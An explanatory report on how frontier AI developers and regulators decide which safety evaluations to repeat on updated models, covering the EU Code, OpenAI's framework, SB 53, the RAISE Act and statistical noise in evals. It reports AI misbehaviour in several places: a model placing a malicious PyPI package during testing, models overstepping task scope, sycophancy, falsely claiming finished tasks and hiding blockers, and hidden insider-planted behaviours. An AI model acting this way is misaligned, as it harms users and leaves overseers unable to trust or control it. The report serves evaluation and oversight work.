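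A candidate that meets the conditions for a given risk doesn't need independent outside evaluation for that risk, either before or after release. If it meets them for every risk, the company can also skip the six-month updates. The Code also doesn't require the company to publish a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe model. The company still has to do its own assessment before release, and its report to the AI Office must explain how the model met each condition. So the exemptions mostly reduce what people outside the company and the AI Office can check.

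Suppose a developer is worried about cyberattacks. Its reference model solves 41.0% of the tasks in a cyberattack benchmark, and the candidate solves 41.3%. Repeated runs of the same model vary by about half a point, so the candidate passes the second condition. But the developer has spent several weeks training the candidate on computer tasks that take a full day, and the benchmark tasks all take less than an hour. The candidate may be much better at carrying out a hundred-step attack even if it is no better at any single step.

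The developer knows about this difference and can foresee that it might matter, so the candidate fails the third condition. It probably fails the first as well, because an attack that the model carries out entirely by itself may be a materially different scenario from one in which it advises a human hacker. The developer must therefore arrange outside testing for cyber risk. It may still be able to skip outside testing for biological risk if the new training doesn't affect that risk, but it can't skip the six-month updates, because that exception requires a pass on every risk. The developer could also run day-long attack tests on both models. If the candidate showed no advantage, the developer would have a much better case that the training hadn't increased the risk.

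The third condition is therefore the most valuable part of the rule, because it makes the developer consider what it knows about the training as well as the scores. The second condition treats a higher score as a sign of danger, which suits capability tests better than alignment tests, so changes in a model's tendencies fall mainly under the third. But the third condition covers only what the developer knows, and a developer that hasn't repeated its alignment evaluations may honestly know of no difference.

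Deliberate tampering is even harder to detect. If an insider hid a behavior that the benchmarks never bring out, the candidate could meet all three conditions, and outside evaluators might never see it. The comparison of scores is therefore only as trustworthy as the separate protections against insiders that the Code requires, including background checks for staff with access to unreleased weights and checks of training data for signs of tampering.

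Despite its weaknesses, the rule requires the reference model itself to be safe. A developer might prefer to argue that its model adds little to the risks competitors' models already create. According to Digital Magazin, the AI Office told signatories in July that they may use such "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence.

### How OpenAI applies the rules

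OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is the company's public summary of how it follows the Code, and it is also the framework that California law requires. OpenAI still uses its older Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI writes that it may run light evaluations "from time to time" to check whether it needs more safeguards or an updated report. Its two possible trigger points are "the release of an updated model" and any reason to believe that "a model's risk profile may have materially changed". Outsiders can easily see when an updated model is released, but OpenAI doesn't promise to test every one. Under the Code, signatories assess risk continuously and run light evaluations at trigger points they have chosen.

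The six-month rule is also looser in OpenAI's version. The Code requires an updated report unless an exception applies, and the first exception requires that capabilities, tendencies and affordances have all stayed the same. OpenAI commits to deciding every six months whether to update, and considers an update unnecessary if capabilities alone "have not materially changed". Suppose a round of post-training leaves a model's test scores unchanged but makes it slightly more likely to hide its mistakes. The Code's first exception would not apply, but an update would still be unnecessary under OpenAI's wording.

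OpenAI would still have to update the report if the change materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risk. Its full internal framework may also be closer to the Code than the public summary is. The summary is stricter than it needs to be in one respect, because OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

Harmful manipulation is a harder problem for OpenAI. The Code names it as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, with measurable risk levels for each. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", lists no risk levels for it, and thinks monitoring after release works better than testing before it. To use the third exception to the six-month rule, OpenAI would have to show that a new version is similarly safe with respect to manipulation, and it is hard to see how it could do that without suitable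 tests.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model pretrained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations would be below the threshold, but three further rounds of training at 10²⁵ operations each would bring its total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and make it a frontier model.

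A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, the report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

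SB 53 requires disclosure more than testing. The assessments it refers to are the ones the developer carries out under its own framework, and it doesn't prescribe which tests to run on a modified version. It also doesn't define "substantially modified", so each large developer must describe in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

Companies can change the definition that determines when the statute applies, but they must publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification. A large developer that doesn't comply with its current framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

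OpenAI's framework gives no separate test for "substantially modified." Its grounds for updating a report apply to models subject to the EU's AI Act, and the closest it has to a general rule is its two trigger points for light evaluations. A California official trying to show that OpenAI should have published a new report for an update would have little to measure the update against.

SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. Unlike the EU Code, the law sets no regular deadline for new public reports on a released model. A developer that hasn't changed its model doesn't have to publish a new transparency report, even if users discover a much better way to draw out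 the model's abilities.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the rules on modified versions are nearly identical to California's, including the undefined phrase "substantially modified". But New York requires more detail in the framework and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million. Developers need the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to report on internal use less often than every three months. That office can also write regulations to implement the law, so it could define "substantially modified" without another statute.

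## Which tests are repeated on a new version, and which are skipped

The laws and the companies' frameworks let developers choose most of the tests. Developers can run some tests on every checkpoint, but others need dozens of people, so cost largely determines which tests they repeat. A typical suite has five layers, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Layer | What testers give the model | What they score | How often they can run it |
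|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks | Tasks in coding, mathematics, science and office work | Correct answers or finished tasks | On every checkpoint |
| Automated dangerous-capability evaluations | Virology questions, software to attack, AI research tasks | Correct answers, or how far the model gets | On every candidate and some earlier snapshots |
| Automated alignment audits | Simulated conversations and jobs that offer chances to misbehave | How often and how badly the model misbehaves | On every candidate |
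| Safeguard tests | Harmful requests, harmless ones that resemble them, and attacks on the protections | Harmful answers, needless refusals, successful attacks | On every candidate, and after any change to the protections |
| Expert red-teaming and uplift trials | People attempting a dangerous or difficult project with the model's help | Experts' ratings, or the gain over working without the model | For major releases |

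### The automated layers

General benchmarks help a developer judge whether a model is more capable overall than the last one. Anthropic combines benchmark results into a single number, using its own version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi reports that Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Fable 5 scored 161. He later estimated that five points on this index roughly double a model's chance of completing a given task, so the two were close. General benchmarks show little about any particular danger, and an overall index can hide a large gain in one dangerous subject, so developers also test those subjects separately.

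Automated tests can still take a lot of computing. In one biology test, a model predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell will assemble correctly. Anthropic ran Opus 5 eight times under each of five conditions and allowed each attempt up to 24 hours on one powerful chip. The 40 attempts could use up to 960 hours of chip time, though a large company can run them all on the same day.

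In a typical automated alignment audit, one AI model plays the users and simulates the tools that the candidate model works with, and another model grades the transcripts. Anthropic scores how readily the candidate helps with misuse, whether it misleads users, and what harmful actions it takes on its own initiative. It also scores inappropriate refusals, because otherwise a model could look perfectly safe by refusing to do anything.

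Safeguard tests need the same balance. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from real users and from people trying to make the model misbehave. Astra handled the unsafe requests more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones.

### Tests with people

For Mythos 5.2, participants had 16 hours to work on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements, with 16 participants per scenario. The exercise could take 512 hours of participants' time, not counting grading. According to the system card findings quoted by thezvi, 13 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the other said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

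Such exercises are hard to use as regression tests. People who repeat an exercise will remember what worked last time. If the developer recruits new people or changes the subject, the change could explain any difference in results. Anthropic's exercise for Mythos 5.1, only two months earlier, had been about a crop disease.

Individual judgments also vary a lot. Two of the chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 considered it as helpful as Mythos 5, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. The most useful ratings for comparing versions came from biologists who had tested both models, and they rated Mythos 5.1 equal to or weaker than Mythos 5.

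### What has to stay the same

A difference between two scores is evidence about the models only if the testers kept everything else the same, including the prompts, tools, computing budget, grader and safeguards.

In one of Anthropic's biology tests, the model studies a set of RNA sequences, predicts how well others will perform and designs new ones. For one form of the test, Anthropic also supplies eight graded reports from earlier attempts and asks the model to improve on them. Every model gets the same reports, all written by the older Claude Mythos Preview. If each model worked from its own reports, a stronger model would also start with better material, and Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the gain came from that.

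Every model also gets the same limit of 24 hours and two million tokens (short fragments of text). This makes the comparison fair but can hide an improvement. A new model might keep making progress for three days where its predecessor would have got stuck after one, and a 24-hour test would not show the difference. A developer that wants both a fair comparison and an estimate of the model's full ability has to run the test twice, once with the old settings and once with the best ones it can find.

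A developer can misreport the settings of its own tests. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 first said that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated business, at "max" effort. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected this to "high". It had also revised the card for Mythos Preview, because readers could have confused Anthropic's internal capability index with the public index it was adapted from.

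Changing the grader can change a score even when the model's behavior is the same, but keeping an old grader can also make scores misleading. thezvi suspects that Fable 5.2 lost marks on some safety tests because its answers were better than the grading rubric allowed for. A developer that changes the grader can regrade the reference model's saved transcripts, which costs much less than running the model again.

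When Fable 5.2's safeguards block a risky cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security, so a cybersecurity test of the two public products would compare different mixtures of models. To compare the abilities of the underlying models, testers have to turn the safeguards off, as Anthropic did with Opus 5.5 when it measured how many known software flaws each model could find.

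Reporting the highest score from several checkpoints, as Anthropic did for Opus 5 in biology, is a cautious way to estimate what a model can do. But the highest of several scores is usually a little higher than a single score, even if the checkpoints are equally capable. If a developer tested five checkpoints of the reference model and only one of the candidate, the candidate could look weaker for that reason alone.

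### Saturated and leaked tests

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. This can happen within months. In July 2026, Opus 5 completed about 10 of the 16 steps on ExploitBench, which tests how well models turn browser flaws into attacks. By November, thezvi considered the benchmark "essentially saturated" by Mythos 5.2. The same model had solved 341 of the 869 problems in ExploitGym, another test of attack skills, so ExploitGym could still measure improvement. Some of its problems have no solution, though, so the highest possible score is below 869.

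A saturated test can also produce a worrying result that the developer doesn't trust. Anthropic tests whether a helpful-only version of a model could run a covert influence campaign against simulated targets. Opus 5 was well below the level needed to run one by itself. Less than six weeks later, Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets weren't real people.

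Those are good reasons to doubt that the model had reached the dangerous level, but they don't show that it hadn't. In the same system card, Anthropic treated its models as able to help with known biological weapons because it couldn't confidently rule that out. The company could have handled manipulation the same way until it had a better test.

A test's questions and answers can also leak into the training data, so a model may remember the answers instead of working them out. The problem tends to grow with each version, because newer models learn from more recent text. The training data for Opus 5 ran to May 2026, for example, and the data for Mythos 5.1 to June. Tests based on published software flaws are especially likely to leak. Anthropic's partner Dyno Therapeutics supplied sequences it had never published for the RNA and virus-shell tests. When a model can search the web during a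 test, developers also have to stop it from looking up the answers. Anthropic publishes a list of the web pages it blocks during Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions.

### Replacing a test

When a developer changes a test, it should run the reference model on the changed test too. Otherwise it can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the test or the new model. Anthropic did this in September 2026, after it updated the Virology Capabilities Test to work with newer models' settings for thinking and effort.

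| Model | Score on the old version | Score on the updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | 0.58 |

Compared with the old scores, Mythos 5.1 would have looked slightly better than Mythos 5 and slightly worse than Opus 5. When all three models are run on the updated test, both comparisons reverse. Anthropic didn't consider the differences meaningful, and all the scores are far above the human experts' average. But a developer that used small changes in this score to decide whether to do a full review could have made the wrong decision.

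A change in how a developer counts successes can have a larger effect. Another of Anthropic's tests asks a model to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus while evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had designed workable DNA for 7 of 10 viruses with at least one screening method. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 had met all five grading criteria for only 1 of 10. These figures don't show that the newer model was much worse, because Anthropic gave different descriptions of what it was counting.

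The standard for "high concern" also changed. In July, a model met it by evading every screening method for at least one virus, but in September it had to meet all five criteria for all 10 viruses with every method. Anthropic plans to retire the test. It doubts that the grading reflects whether the designs would work in a laboratory, which would be a problem even if the scoring rules had stayed the same.

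The RNA test is a better example of improving a measurement while keeping the old comparison. Anthropic found that the original scores, such as the quality of a model's single best design, barely distinguished the newest models. It added other scores, including the quality of the typical design, but still used the original ones to decide whether a model had reached the warning levels.

### Leaving out the expensive tests

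For some models that don't advance the frontier, Anthropic may omit studies such as uplift trials because they are unlikely to change its risk assessment. For example, in July 2026 it ran the automated tests for biological weapons on Opus 5 but skipped expert red-teaming and uplift trials, because it judged that the model was no more dangerous in biology than Mythos 5.

There is a good case for skipping expert trials on a weaker model. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only three weeks after Mythos 5.1, and it would be hard to recruit experts, run a careful trial and grade the results in that time. If experts have already tested a stronger model and the developer has judged its risk acceptable, testing a weaker one may add little. The experts' time is probably better spent on the next model that is more capable.

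But the argument is only as good as the evidence that the new model is weaker. The automated biology tests didn't show that Opus 5 was weaker, and much of Anthropic's evidence came from the three protein-design runs. Expert red-teaming could have provided stronger evidence, but Anthropic skipped it because it had already concluded that Opus 5 was weaker.

The conclusion also affected the safeguards. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same level of biological protections as Opus 4.8, which were less strict than those on Fable 5. thezvi asks why Fable 5 would need stricter protections if Opus 5 didn't. Two months later, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the stricter protections.

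thezvi accepts the comparison with Mythos 5 provided that someone has checked whether it matters that Opus 5 is faster and costs half as much. An attacker with a fixed budget could make twice as many attempts with Opus 5. Anthropic could have addressed some of these doubts by asking a few of the experts who had tested Mythos 5 to spend a day or two with Opus 5 and say which was more useful.

### Using one model's results for another

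When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it didn't repeat its safety evaluations for gpt-5-thinking-pro, because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies". Both were the same model, which worked through a problem before answering, but gpt-5-thinking-pro used a setting that let it do more of this work in parallel.

This is reasonable for many alignment and safeguard tests, since the model has the same weights and the same training in what to refuse. It is less convincing for capabilities. If a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. The extra attempts help only if the model or the user can recognize the right answer, but with code they can often check by running it.

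A higher score could have changed OpenAI's decision in cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, where it had placed gpt-5-thinking below the High threshold. OpenAI could argue that a higher score wouldn't have mattered in biology, where it already treated the model as having reached that threshold and applied the matching safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice, published a month earlier, gives more computing time per answer as an example of a change that can undermine an earlier assessment.

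Developers also carry over their safeguards. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Reusing safeguards saves design work, but the developer still has to check that they work on the new weights.

OpenAI repeats many of the tests that take fewer resources to run, even for small updates. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the company's system card for an October update to two existing models, has results for harmful requests, users under 18, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), mental health conversations, false statements and deception.

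### What the repeated tests found in late 2026

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic repeated tests from all five layers and found several regressions. The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It accepted users' unverifiable claims of authorization more readily than Opus 5. It was also more willing than recent models to follow a system prompt's instructions to state falsehoods when it judged the harm to be low. However, it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim to have finished a task.

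On Anthropic's overall measure of misaligned behavior, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk came from incidents in which Claude models acted against real systems during cybersecurity tests. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 took great trouble to place a malicious package on PyPI, the website that supplies most software written in Python.

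Anthropic's investigation found two recurring problems. Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. Anthropic's tests had already picked up milder forms of both, which earlier system cards described, but the company had not expected the problems to be this serious.

Small regressions can also add up. After Mythos 5.1 did worse on single harmful requests, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly on questions about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. In November, thezvi again noticed "slippage" on some of Fable 5.2's safeguard measures, but he thought most of the rates were still very high and wasn't worried. These comparisons involve different models and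 tests, so they don't prove a steady decline.

Anthropic repeated the human exercises for Mythos 5.2 and again found a modest improvement. No report from the exercise had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agreed that the model was below Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons, but complained that Anthropic hadn't said what result would have put it above. He worries that a series of modest gains could end in a sudden jump that these exercises don't predict. If Anthropic published the cutoff before the next exercise, a high score would be harder to explain away.

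OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests OpenAI uses to judge each capability threshold from "additional informational assessments", which helps readers see which scores matter to the decision. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released to the public after finding that it met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for OpenAI's High biology threshold.

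When OpenAI repeated its safeguard tests on the GPT-6.2 models, it found that both resisted jailbreaks less well than before, so before release it adjusted what they would refuse. thezvi considers the problem only partly solved. Such a change creates a new release candidate, so the developer needs to rerun at least the safeguard tests, including those for needless refusals.

On most alignment tests, the GPT-6.2 models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra. However, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding product. Customers who use the models without those instructions may not see the same reduction.

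thezvi argues that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. His second reason is the stronger one. If a more capable model misbehaves just as often, each failure can do more damage.

### Tests that developers added after failures

Many of the tests in these suites were added after something went wrong. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

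OpenAI's public account said that the update did well on automated tests and that users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly "off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead based on the other results. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people often approve of answers that agree with them. The user trial had a similar weakness because it also measured what people liked.

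OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch. The second change may be more important because it lets staff stop a release when something seems wrong, even if nobody has written a test for it.

Anthropic's suite also changed after its cybersecurity incidents. The system card for Mythos 5.1 has a section on out-of-scope attacks that the July card for Opus 5 didn't have. By November, Anthropic was testing whether a model would publish harmful material in public software repositories, behavior that closely matches the PyPI incident.

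OpenAI added a test after a 2026 security incident involving one of its models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measures whether a model stays within the scope of its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol failed it 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) includes a task of this kind, in which the model works on difficult ExploitGym problems and must not exploit a honeypot, a weakness left by testers as bait.

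The fall from 48% to 0% is encouraging, but OpenAI had also changed its training after the incident. In an update on preparing to release Astra, OpenAI wrote that it had trained the model to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests and respect restrictions more reliably. When a developer trains against a known failure and then tests for it, a good score may show only that the model has learned to avoid that situation. A good score on a test with a different kind of temptation would be better evidence that the model had learned to respect limits in general.

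Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised it to explain which alignment tests it had built after training and how the honeypot test related to the training and the incident. It also added a warning that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

Developers drop tests from their suites as well as adding them. The honeypot task appears under "Obeying Restrictions" in the September card for GPT-6 Astra, but not under the same heading in the October card for GPT-6 Sol and Luna. In July, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. That system card has a section on overconfidence, but the one for Mythos 5.1 doesn't. CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, was in the July card, missing from the list of capability tests in September and back in November. A developer may have good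 reasons for these changes, such as a lack of time or a test that no longer works. But if it doesn't list the tests it has dropped, readers can't tell whether it has fixed a problem or stopped measuring it.

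## Telling a real change from noise

The same model can get different scores when a developer repeats a test with the same tasks, settings and grader. Staff need to know how much scores vary between identical runs before they treat a higher score as a reason for a full review, or an equal score as reassurance.

In September 2026, OpenAI published benchmark results for GPT-6 Astra and changed several of them within hours. According to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact checkpoint, the run, and the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench went from 5.5%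 to 11.5%. OpenAI then considered restoring the lower score because customers couldn't use the reasoning level behind the higher one.

A different setting, not chance, changed Sol's score, and the statistics below don't cover that kind of error, which can be very large. The creator of ARC-AGI-3, another benchmark, measured Astra at 99.9% with a powerful scaffold and 63% with the standard one.

### Why identical runs give different scores

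The software that runs a language model normally picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, but the same prompt can still produce different answers. This happens because computers round off the numbers in their calculations, and the rounding errors depend partly on which other requests the machine is processing. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one the software picks.

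In a long task, one different word can change the result. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran each combination on the full set ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores steadier. In one pair of attempts at temperature zero, the model's first 93 tokens were identical. It then searched a single file in one attempt and a whole directory in the other, and only the attempt that searched the directory fixed the bug.

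The computers that run the test can also affect the score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic gave one Claude model the same tasks under six different limits on memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones, partly because fewer tasks crashed and partly because generous limits let it use methods that needed more memory. Anthropic recommends skepticism about differences below 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the testers have documented and matched their setups.

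The simplest way to measure this noise is to test the reference model twice and compare the results. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this for alignment tests on two small open models. Across 40 combinations of fine-tuned version and settings, two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 points on questions about self-interest. Very little of this difference came from the AI grader, which gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored 600 replies.

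Results on individual tasks are less stable than the total score. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 11.5% of 980 web-development tasks flipped between pass and fail across two runs of the same model at temperature zero. The instability may be concentrated in borderline tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one agent five times on 32 test cases, and the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16.

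### The standard error of a score

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, took the formulas that other sciences use for experiments and applied them to language model tests. The starting point is to treat the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger supply of similar tasks. If a model passes a proportion p of n independent tasks, then

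SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 500 tasks and a score of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or 2.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, so it runs from about 56% to 64%. For tasks with partial credit, the standard error is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by √n.

Chance contributes to this error in two ways. The model might have answered the same tasks differently, and the testers might have chosen different tasks. In *New Report* (2026), the US standards agency NIST therefore distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Developers need the second figure to judge a danger, because attackers won't limit themselves to the tasks in the benchmark.

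Running every task K times reduces only the chance variation between answers to the same task. In Miller's formula, the squared standard error for n tasks is (V₁ + V₂/K)/n, where V₁ is the variance between tasks and V₂ is the average variance between answers to the same task. Ten runs of 500 tasks therefore provide less information than one run of 5,000 different tasks, and a developer that treats the ten runs as 5,000 independent results will overstate its score's precision.

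### Comparing two models task by task

In an invented example, a reference model solves 300 of 500 tasks (60%) and the candidate solves 320 (64%). If the developer knows only the two totals, it has to combine their standard errors:

SE of the difference = √(2.19² + 2.15²) = 3.07 points

The gain of 4 points is only 1.3 standard errors, which is too small to be statistically significant. The usual threshold is 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces a difference at least that large only 5% of the time.

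But both models attempted the same tasks, so the developer can compare them on each one.

| | Candidate solves | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solves | 270 | 30 |
| Reference fails | 50 | 150 |

The models got the same result on 420 tasks. Some of those tasks are easy and some are hard, and that variation makes the two totals uncertain without helping to show which model is better. A paired comparison removes it. For each task, the developer subtracts the reference model's result from the candidate's, which gives +1 on 50 tasks, −1 on 30 and 0 on the rest. The standard error of the average difference is

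SE = √(variance of the differences/n) = √((0.16 − 0.04²)/500) = 1.78 points

where 0.16 is the share of tasks on which the models differ. The same gain is now 2.2 standard errors, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 7.5 points.

McNemar's test reaches the same conclusion using only the 80 tasks on which the models differ. If neither model were better, each of those tasks would be equally likely to favor either one, like the toss of a coin. With b tasks that only the candidate solves and c that only the reference solves, the test statistic is

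(b − c)²/(b + c) = (50 − 30)²/80 = 5.0

A test statistic above 3.84 (1.96²) is significant at the 5% level. Chance would produce a split this uneven about 3% of the time. If these were cyberattack tasks, the developer would have reasonable evidence that the candidate is more capable than the reference model, though not of how much more.

To make this comparison, the developer needs the result of every task for both models. An outsider who sees only the overall scores of 60% and 64% in a system card can't make it. Both models must also have attempted the same tasks, which doesn't always happen. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of trouble with the test infrastructure.

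McNemar's test measures whether gains outweigh losses, so it can miss large changes that cancel out. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) fine-tuned a model on medicine and checked its answers in other subjects. Its accuracy in those subjects rose by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of its answers switched between right and wrong. On a safety test, a candidate might refuse 40 requests that the reference model answered and answer 40 that the reference model refused. The score would stay the same even if the newly answered requests were the most dangerous ones.

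Staff therefore need to read the tasks whose results changed as well as count them. Some results will have changed by chance. At the rate in *WatchPoint*, about 58 of 500 tasks would flip between two runs of an unchanged model, compared with the 80 that changed in the example.

### Related tasks

These formulas assume the tasks are independent, but tests often contain groups of related tasks, such as ten attacks on the same program or one question in ten languages. A model that knows the program will probably do well on all ten attacks, so the group provides less information than ten unrelated tasks.

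Miller's correction adds a term for each pair of tasks in the same group. If dᵢ is the difference between the models on task i, and d̄ is the average difference, then

SE² (corrected) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄)

where the sum covers every task i paired with every other task j in its group. When results within a group are unrelated, the products tend to cancel. When they rise and fall together, the products add up and the standard error grows. Miller applied the equivalent correction for a single model's score to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error tripled. The test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

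If the 500 tasks in the example came in 50 groups of ten, even a weak correlation of 0.1 within groups would multiply the squared standard error by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The standard error would rise from 1.78 to 2.45 points, so the gain would be only 1.6 standard errors and no longer significant. Writing ten versions of one task takes less work than writing ten different tasks, but it adds less precision.

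### How many tasks a test needs

A test's power is the probability that it will detect a real change of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of tasks needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

where V is the variance of the differences between the models and δ is the change to detect. If the models differ on 16% of tasks, V is about 0.16, and detecting a change of 2 points takes 7.85 × 0.16/0.02², or about 3,100 tasks. Detecting 1 point takes four times as many. A test with 500 tasks can reliably detect only a change of 5 points, and it would miss a real change of 4 points about 40% of the time.

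Even at 80% power, the test misses one real change in five. A developer would need about 5,200 tasks to detect a 2-point change 95% of the time.

Many safety tests are far smaller. ExploitBench uses 41 software flaws. A pass-or-fail test with 41 tasks and the same amount of disagreement between models could reliably detect only changes of about 17 points or more. For Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable change is between 11 and 23 points, depending on the models.

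When new tasks are hard to write, developers can detect smaller differences between models by running each existing task several times. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing reduces that to 8 points, and averaging many answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

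Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, at a typical level of variation, nine full runs of each agent are enough to detect a 2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified, and 36 are enough to detect a 1-point difference. These figures apply to that exact set of tasks and don't account for the chance that another 500 tasks would have favored the other agent.

Testers usually have only a few long, open-ended tasks, so they need to repeat each one many times. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave six combinations of agent and model the same machine-learning task 52 times each. With only three runs of each, the weaker of two combinations would have come out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. Reliable comparisons would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs per combination. Anthropic had three runs in total when it compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5 on protein design.

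### Forty tests at once

A regression suite may contain dozens of tests. If 40 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, an unchanged model has an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of setting off at least one, and will set off two on average. A developer that ordered a full review after every alarm would review almost every update.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 40 tests must then meet a 0.125% level, so a difference must exceed 3.23 standard errors instead of 1.96. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that keeping the same power would take about 2.11 times as many tasks. Without the extra tasks, a test that had an 80% chance of catching a real change would catch it only about a third of the time. The 4-point gain in the example, at 2.2 standard errors, would no longer raise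 an alarm.

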